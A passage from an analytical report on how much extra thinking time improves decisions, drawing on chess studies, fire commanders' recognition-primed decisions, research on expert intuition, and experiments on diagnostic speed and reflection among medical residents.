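Regan's method also counts the smaller errors. A strong chess program first assigns a value to every legal move. A statistical model, fitted to classical games between players with nearly equal ratings, then estimates how likely players at each level are to choose each move. Regan can use the moves in a set of games to estimate the rating at which such play would be typical. A result of 2575 in rapid chess means the moves were about as good as those a 2575-rated player makes in classical games.

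In *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018), Regan gives preliminary results for elite rapid events. At the Melody Amber tournaments, the Monaco series that Chabris and Hearst had studied, players had 25 minutes plus ten seconds per move. This was about a quarter of the normal time, and they played 200 to 210 points below their usual level. At the World Rapid Championships, where players had ten minutes less, the drop was 280 to 290 points.

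The additional blunders, fewer than two per 1,000 moves, would explain far less than a 200-point rating drop. They would lower the rating of an average player in an equal field by about 25 points if each turned a draw into a loss, or about 50 if each turned a win into a loss. The two analyses may not cover exactly the same games, but the difference is large enough to suggest that most of the harm comes from smaller errors.

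Regan's figures also give a rough estimate of how many points players lose each time their thinking time is halved. The table adds Kasparov's result, assuming he divided a normal amount of time evenly among his boards. It also includes the chess master Greg Shahade's estimate, which Regan thought about right, that cutting classical time by 25–30% would lower performance by about 30 points.

| Comparison | Time remaining | Points lost | Points per halving |
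|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly shortened classical game (Shahade's estimate) | 70–75% | 30-odd | About 70 |
| Classical to Monaco rapid | About 25% | 200–210 | About 100 |
| Monaco rapid to World Rapid | About 70% | About 80 | About 150 |
| Kasparov, one board to four or eight | 12.5–25% | About 100 | 33–50 |

For elite players between rapid and classical speeds, a gain of around 100 Elo points per doubling of time seems a reasonable central estimate. Against an otherwise equal opponent, a player with twice as much time would then score about 64% on average, and one with four times as much about 76%.

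The first three rows also suggest that each halving of time lowers performance more at rapid speeds than near normal tournament time. If that trend continued, doubling the normal time would add fewer than 70 points. This is quite speculative, since one of the three figures is an experienced player's guess, the World Rapid Championships have a different field of players, and nobody in these comparisons had more than the usual time.

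Kasparov's loss is smaller than we would expect from the other rows. His rating came from results against weaker opponents, while Regan's figures come from the moves, so the two may not measure quite the same thing. Some players may also be unusually good at fast chess. Magnus Carlsen won the three rapid games that decided the 2018 world championship, and Regan rated his play in them at 2945, above his normal level. The margin of error was 190 points either way, and Regan has noticed that the winner's figure is often too high when the loser puts up little resistance. Still, Regan also found no drop in Carlsen's play in his tie-break games two years earlier.

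Players may also change their style when they have less time. Carow and Witzig (2024), in *Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess*, studied six World Cups, in which tied players continue against each other at a faster speed. They measured the risk of a move by how much the position's value varied across the opponent's likely replies. Less time led players to choose safer moves, especially in games they had to win to stay in the competition. If safer moves lead to positions where it is harder to blunder, blunder counts will understate what players lost by having less time.

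### Less time does not mean no search

People could accept a figure of 100 points per halving of thinking time and still disagree about the roles of recognition and search. Half a minute is enough to calculate several short lines, and De Groot's Position A required calculating only three once the player had thought of the winning capture. Comparing rapid with classical chess therefore measures the value of the later minutes of thought, not how well a grandmaster would play without calculating.

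Gobet expects a sixfold cut to do much more damage, but this assumes that the quality of play depends fairly directly on how many positions a player examines. By the earlier formula for depth, a player who considers three moves at each step and examines a sixth as many positions loses only 1.6 steps of depth. Search could therefore be essential to playing well even if the last five-sixths of it adds fairly little.

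Chabris and Hearst wrote that skilled players with more time can both recognise more patterns and analyse further ahead, and Gobet called this an obvious prediction of his own theory. Because recognition also operates during search, a shortage of time reduces both, so studying play under time pressure cannot cleanly separate the two. Chabris and Hearst suspected that the argument over which one dominates was "perhaps fruitless". Gobet disagreed and proposed other tests, including records of players thinking aloud and computer models of how they choose moves.

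An average over all moves can also hide large effects in a few positions. In a game of 40 moves, 36 might be easy at any speed and four hard. If the player gets three of the hard moves right with full time but only two with little time, accuracy falls only from 97.5% to 95%, but the number of mistakes doubles. Extra time can therefore matter a great deal for winning the game even if it hardly affects the typical move.

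Chess positions differ a lot in how easy it is to go wrong. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes a study of 24.6 million online games and 880,000 games by some of the world's best players. The researchers looked only at positions with fewer than six pieces, where they could be sure whether a move was a mistake. Players erred more often when a larger share of the available moves were mistakes. More time can only help with a move the player might otherwise get wrong, so averaging over every move in a game will make the value of extra time seem small.

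### Why longer thoughts go with worse moves

In professional chess games, players are less likely to find the best move when they think longer, though this may not mean that thinking does harm. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 classical games between players rated at least 2500. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which are often memorised, and checked whether the others matched the first choice of the chess program Stockfish. For each additional minute a player spent on a move, the chance of a match was 2.3 percentage points lower. It was still 1.6 points lower after the researchers accounted for the complexity of the position, the gap between the best and second-best moves, and the time left on the clock.

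The comparison was within the same player and game, so the result does not simply reflect slow players being weaker. But players choose how long to think, and they think longer when they are struggling. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of finding the right move in an easy position after 30 seconds. In a hard position, the chance is 30% after 30 seconds and 50% after five minutes. If the player spends 30 seconds on the easy position and five minutes on the hard one, the longer thought will have the lower success rate, even though the extra time raised the chance of finding the right move in the hard position by 20 percentage points.

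Sunde and colleagues were aware of this problem, but their measures of difficulty can remove only part of it, because two positions that are equally complex for Stockfish may not be equally difficult for a particular person. A player who recognises the right plan will often move quickly and well, while one who does not will think for longer and may still go wrong. This is the researchers' main explanation for the result.

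They also found that, among moves that took equally long, players did better when they had more time left. With ten more minutes on the clock, players were 0.6 percentage points more likely to choose the program's move. This might be because having a comfortable amount of time reduces stress, as they suggest. But a player with ten minutes left will usually spend three of them on a move only if it looks very difficult, while a player with an hour left may do so in a fairly ordinary position, so the player with more time could do better because the problems are easier. When thinking time was not held constant, players with more time left did worse.

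Players also think on their opponent's time. A player may work out a reply while the opponent thinks for ten minutes, then play it in five seconds. The record shows a very fast and probably good move, despite the long deliberation behind it. The same happens when a player calculates a sequence of moves at the start and then plays the rest quickly. Sunde and colleagues got similar results when they took the time and quality of earlier moves into account. That may address part of this problem, but the clock is still a poor measure of total thought.

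In 2026 they published a version of the study in the journal PNAS as *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*. According to Silicon Canals, a news site, players again tended to make better moves when they had more time available, but worse ones when they spent longer on a move. The Neuroscience News headline *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* goes well beyond this evidence. Sunde says that longer thinking may reflect greater perceived difficulty. He also thinks that people who do not grasp a situation quickly find it hard to calculate their way out. That may be true, but testing it requires an experiment that makes people stop earlier or continue for longer. The same kind of experiment will be needed when a reasoning model writes more on the questions it gets wrong.

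Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of spending slightly longer on a move with the disadvantage of having less time later. Skilled players balanced the two, much as the theory of the value of computation recommends, while weaker players spent too long on individual moves. For a skilled player, shifting a few seconds from one move to another would therefore gain almost nothing on average, because the seconds help about equally wherever the player spends them, but losing them altogether would still do harm.

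### Giving players more time on the same position

Keeping the position fixed and varying the thinking time is a cleaner way to measure the returns to deliberation. Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave expert players complex positions and varied how long they could think before choosing a move. They also compared the first move each player thought of with the one chosen after deliberation. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) reports that the players were better off thinking.

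This design probably comes closest to measuring deliberation as this report defines it, because no opponent affects the outcome and each player is compared with himself. Still, the first move a player mentions may not be the one he would have played in a hurry, since people sometimes mention a move just to rule it out. Asking for a quick choice avoids this problem. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), players were asked for a fast choice, then other candidate moves, and then the best move. The less skilled players had more trouble in tactical positions, which depend on short-term calculation, than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure.

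Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, found two positions that had each occurred thousands of times on Lichess, in games with time limits from one minute per player to 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move. They estimated how much thinking could help by comparing the moves that the chess engine Stockfish chose after looking one step and 15 steps ahead. It chose the same move both times in one position, but in the other the deeper search found a move that raised the chance of winning by about 0.15.

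Players in slower games thought for longer in both positions, especially the second. Their moves improved only in the second, and the improvement levelled off after an initial rise. One would expect this if thought has value only when it can change the choice, and if finding the better move takes a certain amount of time. Comparing players by the time left on their clocks gave much the same result.

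Lichess players choose their game speed, so those in one-minute games may differ from those in longer games even when their ratings are similar. The analysis also covers only two positions. It includes about 12,000 moves from each, so the averages are precise, but they do not show how common either kind of position is.

In the position where thinking helped, weaker players improved a lot with more time. Stronger players improved less, because they already chose good moves in the fastest games. This result seems to conflict with van Harreveld and colleagues' finding that a shortage of time reduces the advantage of strong players. If weaker players always gained more from extra time, taking it away should increase that advantage.

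The difficulty of the positions could explain the difference. Strong players gain little from more time on a problem they can solve almost immediately, while weaker players may need a minute. On a harder problem, the strong players may need the minute, and the weaker ones may fail however long they think. A game contains both kinds of problem, so the average effect of time on the gap between two players depends on how many of each they meet.

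## How skilled players search

Experiments with clocks show roughly how much an extra minute helps a chess player, but not how the player uses it. Psychologists have studied this by asking players to think aloud, writing programs that imitate their thinking, and fitting such programs to recorded moves. De Groot's records suggested that grandmasters search about as much as experts but benefit more from it. Whether this is true depends heavily on the position.

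### More search on harder positions

When Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players complex positions, the stronger ones searched deeper and faster and examined far more positions. The study had only four players: a grandmaster, an international master (the title just below grandmaster), an expert and a class B player. Each thought aloud for up to 30 minutes per position. In a separate test, they had ten seconds to find the winning move in each of 49 problems, too little time for much calculation.

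| Player (rating) | Positions visited | Positions per minute | Deepest line, in single moves | Solved in ten seconds, out of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster (2550) | 370 | 12 | 25 | 23 |
| International master (2500) | 405 | 14 | 24 | 18 |
| Expert (2100) | 153 | 7 | 18 | 4 |
| Class B player (1750) | 88 | 3 | 11 | 2 |

The three search columns are averages over three positions, or two for the class B player. The grandmaster's 370 positions are about ten times the 35 moves that de Groot's grandmasters mentioned on Position A. The grandmaster's longest line was 39 single moves.

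Position A was too easy to show how far ahead masters can look. A player who can judge the resulting positions needs to look only nine single moves ahead to see that White is winning, and the deepest lines of Gobet's Swiss masters averaged 9.1. A master able to look 25 moves ahead had no reason to do so. Comparing how many tokens two language models use on easy questions could mislead in the same way.

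Difficulty explains only part of the difference. One of the three positions came from de Groot's experiments, and the players got the same instructions as de Groot's players. Euwe had spent seven minutes on that position and visited 25 positions, while the new grandmaster used all 30 minutes and visited 310. De Groot took notes by hand and may have missed some moves, but a gap that large probably also reflects how hard the players tried. The amount of search recorded is therefore a poor measure of how much a player can search.

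More search did not guarantee a better move. On the position from de Groot, the researchers graded the class B player's choice above the grandmaster's, although the position has no single correct answer and the grades rested partly on their own judgement. About half of the positions the grandmaster visited were repeats. Without repeats, his average falls from 370 positions to 182 and the class B player's from 88 to about 59, so the gap between the players shrinks but remains large.

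One player at each level may not be typical of that level. *Expertise in complex decision making* reports a study in which 22 players thought aloud about two positions, and again the grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the experts and class A players. If strong players examine several times as many positions per minute as weaker players, an extra minute gives them more search as well as better-chosen search. The benefit still depends on whether the position needs more search.

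### How stored patterns lengthen and shorten a search

Gobet explains these differences with templates, the large, flexible patterns that he and Simon added to chunking theory. A template has slots for the details that vary between similar positions. His 1997 paper, *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, applies templates to search and includes a computer model called SEARCH.

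As in chunking theory, recognition can suggest moves at every step of the search. A template's slots also make it easier to update the mental picture of the position after each imagined move. Mental pictures fade and interfere with each other as a line gets longer, but a player who can quickly store the position in long-term memory loses less of it. Some templates are also linked, such as one for a position from a particular opening and one for an endgame that often follows. The player can then think about where the game is heading without working through every move in between.

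In Gobet's model, search gets deeper as the number of stored patterns grows, quickly at first and then more slowly. This fits earlier studies, which found slight differences in average depth between stronger and weaker players. However, Gobet set some of the model's parameters arbitrarily, which makes the fit weaker evidence for the model.

The later results on complex positions are harder to fit to the model. Average depth rose by about two single moves for every 200 rating points, compared with 0.6 in the Swiss sample. The model predicts that the increase slows down at the highest ratings, but four players are too few to tell whether it does.

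Templates can also shorten a search, because a player who recognises the position at the end of a line as winning can stop there. The psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave players up to ten minutes on tactical positions. Players of about master strength examined 52 positions on average, while the international master and grandmaster in the study examined only 23 and did not look as far ahead.

Gobet suggests that improving players first learn which moves go with which patterns, so they search faster and deeper. Reliable judgements of the resulting positions take longer to learn, and once players can make them, they need to search less. This is plausible, but it means the theory can fit both experts who search more than others and experts who search less. A stricter test would be to predict which positions experts can judge on sight and which they have to calculate.

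The Swiss data support the broader claim that search alone does not explain good moves. Players' ratings accounted for 29% of the variation in the quality of their moves on Position A. After Gobet controlled for search depth and the number of positions visited, ratings still accounted for 18%. That 18% probably includes the effect of recognition, although he did not measure recognition directly.

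The masters considered fewer first moves than the class A players did. They also more often re-examined the same move immediately instead of jumping to an alternative.

### Inferring plans from moves

Researchers can study how players search by writing a program that plans ahead in a human-like way, adjusting its settings until it predicts a person's moves, and seeing which settings change as the person improves. This approach does not rely on players' own reports.

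Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied planning with a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows by nine columns. The first to get four in a row wins. The rules are simple, but the game has about 12 million billion possible positions, so players have plenty of room to plan.

Their program first estimates the value of a position by counting patterns of pieces and giving each a weight. It then looks ahead along whichever line currently seems best. Suppose one move looks worth 2.3 and another 1.8. The program examines the first, finds a reply that reduces its value to 0.3, and switches to the second. It drops moves that look bad, adds some random error to its estimates, and sometimes misses a pattern, as people do. Planning depth is the length of the best line it has found when it stops.

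With settings fitted to each player, the program predicted about 41% of the moves it had not been fitted to. Versions without the look-ahead or the oversights predicted less well. The squares it visited while searching also matched fairly well with where players looked. People who knew the game could hardly tell its play from a human's, judging correctly only 55% of the time.

Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents. By the last session, they had gained about 90 Elo points, enough to score roughly 63% against players of their original strength. Their fitted planning depth had increased by about one move, even though they were playing faster. The researchers attribute 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The quality of the pattern weights, if anything, declined slightly.

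A sample of 1,000 phone app users also planned deeper and overlooked less as they played their first 100 games. Their pattern weights improved too, perhaps because they had started out worse. Practice can therefore improve quick judgement as well as planning, if there is room for improvement.

Better recognition could be what makes the deeper planning possible, so these results do not necessarily favour search over recognition. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the program uses to evaluate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that perceiving these patterns more sharply lets players evaluate positions faster and so plan further ahead in the same time.

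*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes the game as relatively simple. A beginner can see that three in a row is dangerous, but many important patterns in chess take years to learn. Knowledge of patterns probably accounts for more of the difference between experts and novices in chess than in this game, as van Opheusden and colleagues also expect.

Deeper planning did not always produce better play. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned about 0.6 moves deeper with 20 seconds than with 5, but their estimated playing strength fell by about 30 Elo points, with a standard error of 24. Elite chess players seem to gain 100 points per doubling of time, which would have added 200 points over these two doublings. The result is consistent with no effect, but not with a gain anywhere near that large.

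According to the researchers, people overlooked more patterns under the longest time limit, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead. But it is odd that more time would make people less observant, and the fitted program might instead be counting other kinds of mistakes as oversights. Either way, a thinker can search more deeply without getting better answers, so search depth cannot substitute for performance when measuring the returns to deliberation.

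The depth estimates depend on the program. Its best-fitting depths were four to six moves, more than players said they planned and more than earlier studies had found. One reason is that the program stops searching at random times, often long after its choice has settled. When the researchers made it stop once its choice was unlikely to change, the estimates fell but depth still increased with skill, so that increase is more trustworthy than the number of moves.

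Planning is also hard to study because nobody can observe it directly. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers mostly infer it from how well a model predicts people's choices. Two different ways of thinking can lead to the same move, so a good prediction does not prove that the model describes how the player thought. The eye movements and the memory test help because they provide evidence besides the moves themselves.

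### Thinking longer where it is worth more

Skilled players might also gain by being better at choosing when to think. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues examined this in more than 12 million Lichess games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025). They estimated the benefit of thinking in each position by comparing Stockfish's one-step and 15-step searches, as in the earlier study of two Lichess positions. If both searches chose the same move, the estimated benefit was zero.

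Players thought longer when the benefit was larger, at every time limit. When the benefit rose from zero to 0.4, average thinking time increased by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The relationship was modestly stronger among higher-rated players. Even for them, the correlation between thinking time and benefit within a game was no more than about 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time had other causes.

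A player can't know in advance whether thinking longer will change the move. In one of the researchers' examples, a quick search slightly prefers a king move, and a deeper search shows that it is the only good move. The extra search doesn't change the choice, so its measured benefit is zero. But a player who was unsure about the alternatives would still have had good reason to check them.

The researchers therefore also estimated the expected benefit of further thought, which is higher when several moves look similar and their values are uncertain. This predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Even in positions where the actual benefit was zero, players took longer when the expected benefit was higher. They seem to respond to uncertainty, as they should under the theory of the value of computation, though they may do so out of habit rather than by calculating the benefit.

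Players also need to consider how useful the time would be later in the game. Russek and colleagues found that each additional second players used reduced their chance of winning by more than the last, especially when little time was left. An ideal player would speed up as the clock ran down, but people adjusted less than they should have and were slowest in the middle of the game. They may move quickly at the start because they have memorised their opening moves, which a measure based on Stockfish does not account for.

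Players save their time for positions where their first idea may be wrong, so these results also support the earlier explanation of why longer thinking went with worse moves in professional games.

The measure uses a one-step search by Stockfish as a crude substitute for a human's first impression. This search may resemble a strong player's impression more than a beginner's, which could make skill appear to have an effect when it has none. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a program trained to imitate weaker players, and the effect remained. They did not test whether players spent the right amount of time or examined the right moves.

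There is good evidence that skilled players have better candidate moves and search them faster, but weaker evidence that they choose better when to think. The grandmaster solved 23 of 49 problems in ten seconds, while the class B player solved two. Skilled players were only modestly better at spending more time where thinking helped more. Neither spoken records nor fitted models show how much an extra minute of thinking improved the choice of move. A grandmaster who considers 300 positions may have settled on the right move after 50, and finding out would require stopping him there.

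### When the first idea is enough, and when it gets in the way

Sometimes a player does not need to deliberate because the first idea is already good. Gary Klein and colleagues (1995) found that the moves chess players thought of first were much better than random legal moves. In the experiment described earlier, where players made a fast choice and later gave their best move, the extra time helped players just below master level but did not help masters.

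A good first idea may not be the best one, though. Russek and colleagues list Klein's study among those in which players made better moves when they had more time. Even the grandmaster failed more than half of the harder problems in the ten-second test. How often a first idea is good enough depends on the positions as well as the player, so the finding does not justify trusting experts' instincts as a general rule.

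A familiar idea can also prevent a player from finding a better one, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Gobet reports that when Saariluoma gave masters positions with two ways to force checkmate, they usually chose a familiar sequence of moves even though the other was shorter. Template theory would predict this, since a familiar pattern brings to mind a whole sequence of moves, along with the judgement that it wins.

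In a real game, the masters' choice would not have changed the result, because a checkmate that takes more moves still wins. Stopping the search at the first certain win is also a sensible use of time. The effect is harmful when the familiar solution leads to a worse result than the alternative, or only appears to work.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) studied players who had found a familiar solution and said they were searching for a better one. The players' eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first solution. They were taking more time without really considering anything new.

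This failure differs from stopping too soon, and more time does not necessarily fix it. Suppose each look at a position has an independent 20% chance of revealing the better move. Ten looks would then find it 89% of the time. But if all ten follow from the same familiar idea, the chance could stay close to 20%, and the earlier formula for repeated attempts would greatly overstate the value of continuing.

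A player affected in this way may sincerely report having searched widely, so a spoken record may not reveal the problem. A better test is to change the position so that the familiar solution no longer works but the better one still does. If the player then finds the better solution, the difficulty was not a lack of skill or time.

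## Judgement in firefighting, medicine and forecasting

Feedback affects the returns to deliberation because people use it to learn which patterns to trust, both when an idea first comes to mind and when they check it. How soon feedback arrives varies by field. A chess player who blunders usually finds out within a few moves, and a fire commander can often see within a minute whether the water is working. But a doctor may never hear what became of a patient, and a political forecaster may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right.

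### How fire commanders decide

Gary Klein studied firefighters before he studied chess players' first ideas. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 American fire officers, with an average of 23 years of experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. The commanders rarely seemed to compare options at all. The researchers had expected commanders who were short of time to compare only two options, and had thought this a radical guess.

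From the interviews the researchers built the recognition-primed decision model, which has four steps:

1. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar kind. This tells him what to aim for, which signs to watch and what to expect next.
2. The most typical action for that kind of situation comes to mind.
3. If there is time, he imagines carrying it out under the present conditions.
4. If it seems to work, he does it. If it has a flaw, he tries to amend it, and if he can't, he moves on to the next action that comes to mind.

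One commander arrived at a highway overpass where a woman was hanging from the supports of a sign while two of his crew held her arms and legs. The usual rescue harness fastens from the front, but she was face down, and he imagined that moving her into position would endanger her and the crew. In less than a minute, he rejected the harness, then a rescue strap with the same drawback, and thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which could go on from behind.

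The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped out of it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could simply have secured her with a rope. Like the weaker players on Position A, he never considered the best option, so comparing the others for longer would not have helped.

Commanders who decide this way do deliberate, one option at a time, since imagining how the harness would work is a short search. The researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At about 80% of them, the commander recognised a familiar situation and the action that went with it, and he compared options directly at fewer than 12%. By the commanders' own estimates, 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

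The exception was a fire at an oil pumping station. A tank had ruptured in the middle of winter, producing a wall of flame over 50 feet high, and the local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it. They compared options directly at 8 of 22 decision points, against 10 of 134 in the other incidents. After two days of fierce argument and little progress, they took the third day off just to plan. The fire took a week to contain, and Klein and colleagues give much of the credit to consultants experienced with such fires, who immediately saw what to do. The chiefs deliberated so much because they lacked useful patterns, and they largely needed help from people who could recognise the situation.

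### What the interviews leave open

The commanders described incidents from memory, and 11 of the 32 had happened more than three years earlier. People may remember what they did but forget an alternative they briefly considered. The commanders also rarely saw themselves as making decisions, so the interviewers had to identify many of the decision points, sometimes by suggesting alternatives. A commander is unlikely to have compared options at a moment that counts as a decision only because an interviewer could think of another option.

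The researchers asked about comparisons first and looked for another account only when a commander could not describe any, which makes it less likely that they led the commanders to the result. But they had no formal check that two people would classify the same decision alike, and they offered the model as a hypothesis that needed further testing. They also did not study whether the decisions were good, so the interviews provide little evidence about whether another minute of thought would have led to better ones.

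Video can make recall more reliable. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) used first-person footage from real incidents in the UK to prompt commanders' recollections, and found that the commanders departed markedly from the decision process that official guidance assumes.

Commanders may also be poor at choosing when to depart from routine. In *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures* (Butler, Bowers and colleagues, 2021), 43 UK commanders faced two simulated emergencies. In one, five children had fallen into a sinkhole, and the guidance allowed commanders to depart from standard procedure to save lives. In the other, a contained fire in a flat, the standard procedure was enough. Only 10 commanders departed from procedure at the sinkhole, and 23 did at the flat. The sinkhole was more stressful, and stress may make people fall back on rules. However, departing from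 a written procedure is not the same as deliberating. A commander who sends one crew into a flat without a second crew to protect it may just be following a habit.

### When intuition deserves trust

Klein spent much of his career studying the successes of expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his studying its errors. When they explored their differences, they found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) starts from Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information provides the answer.

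If that is right, skilled intuition requires valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what will happen or to what an action will achieve. There are probably some warning signs before a burning building collapses. A share's price already reflects the public information about it, so a trader has few valid cues to how the price will change. Valid cues need not make the outcome certain. Poker players, for example, can learn to recognise good bets even though they will lose some of them.

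The person must also have had a chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. But feedback can teach the wrong lesson. An early 20th-century doctor often predicted correctly which of his patients would develop typhoid, because he was infecting them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands.

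Kahneman and Klein also hold that people cannot reliably tell a good intuition from a bad one by how sure they feel. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman was convinced he could predict which candidates would make good officers. He stayed convinced even after results from officer school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. So the decision to trust an intuition should depend on the environment and the person's opportunities to learn it, with little weight given to confidence.

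These conditions apply to tasks more than to whole professions. An auditor may be skilled at judging accounts receivable but much worse at detecting fraud.

One difficulty with the argument is that nobody can observe an environment's validity directly. Kahneman and Klein infer that long-term political forecasting has almost no validity partly from the fact that experts did no better at it than novices. If the experts' failure is the evidence that cues are missing, the missing cues cannot also independently explain that failure. The experts might instead have overlooked cues that someone else could use. One check is to test whether a formula, or a different group of people, does better with the same information.

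### What deliberation can add when cues are weak

Kahneman and Klein are mainly concerned with intuition, but their argument also applies to deliberation. If the available facts are almost useless for predicting a share's future price, thinking about them for an hour will probably improve little on a first impression. So weak intuition is not by itself a reason to expect large returns to deliberation.

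Deliberation should bring higher returns when the answer can be worked out from the facts but the thinker does not recognise it. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at top American universities got this wrong, as did up to 90% at less selective ones, although a few seconds of checking would have exposed the mistake. Arithmetic can check this answer perfectly, but a trader has no comparable way to check a judgement.

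Where cues are weak but not useless, a formula may help. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each test scale and applied those weights mechanically to new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights every time.

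If such inconsistency is mostly random, averaging several separate judgements by the same clinician should also reduce it, but one longer judgement might not. Parallel deliberation could therefore be better than serial deliberation in this case.

In a review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, formulas were more accurate than professionals in 63, about equally accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8.

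Deliberation can also bring in a base rate, which is how often something happens in similar cases. Suppose 5% of loans default, and a loan officer feels uneasy about 60% of the loans that will default and 20% of those that won't. A loan that makes the officer uneasy has only a 14% chance of defaulting. An officer who rereads the application for an hour without considering the 5% default rate could easily end up more confident but no more accurate.

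### Telling doctors to slow down

Up to one in five diagnoses in emergency medicine may be wrong, according to Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*. Many people have blamed such errors on hasty thinking, and slowing down would be a simple remedy if it worked.

Faster diagnoses tend to be more accurate, just as faster chess moves tend to be better. In *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012) gave 25 written cases to 75 Canadian medical graduates and found a correlation of −0.54 between response time and accuracy. The pattern held within 23 of the 25 cases, and it remained after the researchers accounted for the graduates' exam results, so neither harder cases nor weaker graduates fully explain it.

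Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, compared how long each resident (a qualified doctor training in a specialty) took over their own correct and incorrect diagnoses. Correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and incorrect ones 129. But as in chess, people probably take longer over problems they find hard, so the extra time may not have caused the errors. The pattern is also not universal. The residents in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* took about equally long over right and wrong answers.

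To test the effect of extra time itself, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave 20 computer-based cases to two groups of residents with different instructions:

| Instruction | Residents | Average time per case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be as quick as possible without making mistakes | 96 | 69 seconds | 44.5% |
| Be careful, thorough and reflective | 108 | 89 seconds | 45.0% |

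The instruction to be careful added 20 seconds to diagnosis time but had little, if any, effect on accuracy. In both groups, however, incorrect diagnoses took 17 seconds longer than correct ones.

The researchers did not randomly assign residents to the two instructions. The quick group took the test in 2010 and the careful group in 2011. The careful group also took only 29% longer. If elite chess players gain roughly 100 Elo points per doubling of time, as estimated earlier, 29% more time would gain them fewer than 40 points. More time might improve diagnosis by a similarly modest amount that this experiment was too small to detect.

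A larger cut in time seems to do more harm. Researchers at three Saudi hospitals randomly assigned 42 senior residents to work normally or under time pressure, and told the second group after every case that they were behind schedule. The pressured residents averaged 96 seconds per case and an accuracy score of 0.33, compared with 152 seconds and 0.51 for the others. The reminders may also have caused stress, so lost thinking time may not explain the whole difference. Still, the two experiments together fit the prediction that someone who normally stops thinking at a sensible point will lose more from having less time than they would gain from having more.

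Other trials weaken this account. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that slowing down did not improve accuracy in a trial that included emergency physicians as well as residents. Slowing down also did not help in a trial with deliberately misleading cases.

### A structured second look

How doctors use extra time may matter more than how much they get. Mamede and colleagues (2010) tested this with 36 residents in Rotterdam in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*. The residents first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new ones, four of which resembled earlier cases but had different causes. Finally, they reconsidered those four using structured reflection, comparing the findings with each possible diagnosis in turn and looking for expected symptoms that the patient did not have.

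| Average score out of 4 | First-year residents | Second-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| Quick diagnosis, no similar earlier case | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| Quick diagnosis, misleading earlier case | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| Same misleading cases after reflection | 2.31 | 2.03 |

The earlier cases seem to have misled the second-year residents, who often repeated the diagnosis they had just seen. Psychologists call this availability bias, the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of whatever comes to mind easily. These residents regained about three-quarters of their lost accuracy when they reflected on the cases. The first-year residents did better on the cases meant to mislead them than on the others, perhaps because they had not yet learned patterns strong enough to trigger the wrong diagnosis.

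The experiment had no group that simply looked at the cases again, so some of the improvement could have come from the second look itself. Other evidence suggests that an unstructured second look brings little. When 47 residents in Hamilton, Canada, got a chance to reconsider 16 cases, they changed only 8% of their diagnoses, and their average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2. Of the 158 diagnoses that were completely wrong, they changed 28. Their changes were improvements on average, but they mostly did not notice which diagnoses needed changing.

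A set procedure makes people examine even the cases they feel sure about, which may be why it works better, but it also takes more time. AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) reports that two doctors criticised the Rotterdam study for not considering the extra time. They thought doctors would have to use reflection selectively, and nobody had shown how to tell when a case needed it. Confidence would be a poor guide, because in Staal and colleagues' study residents' average confidence explained only about 3% of the differences in their accuracy.

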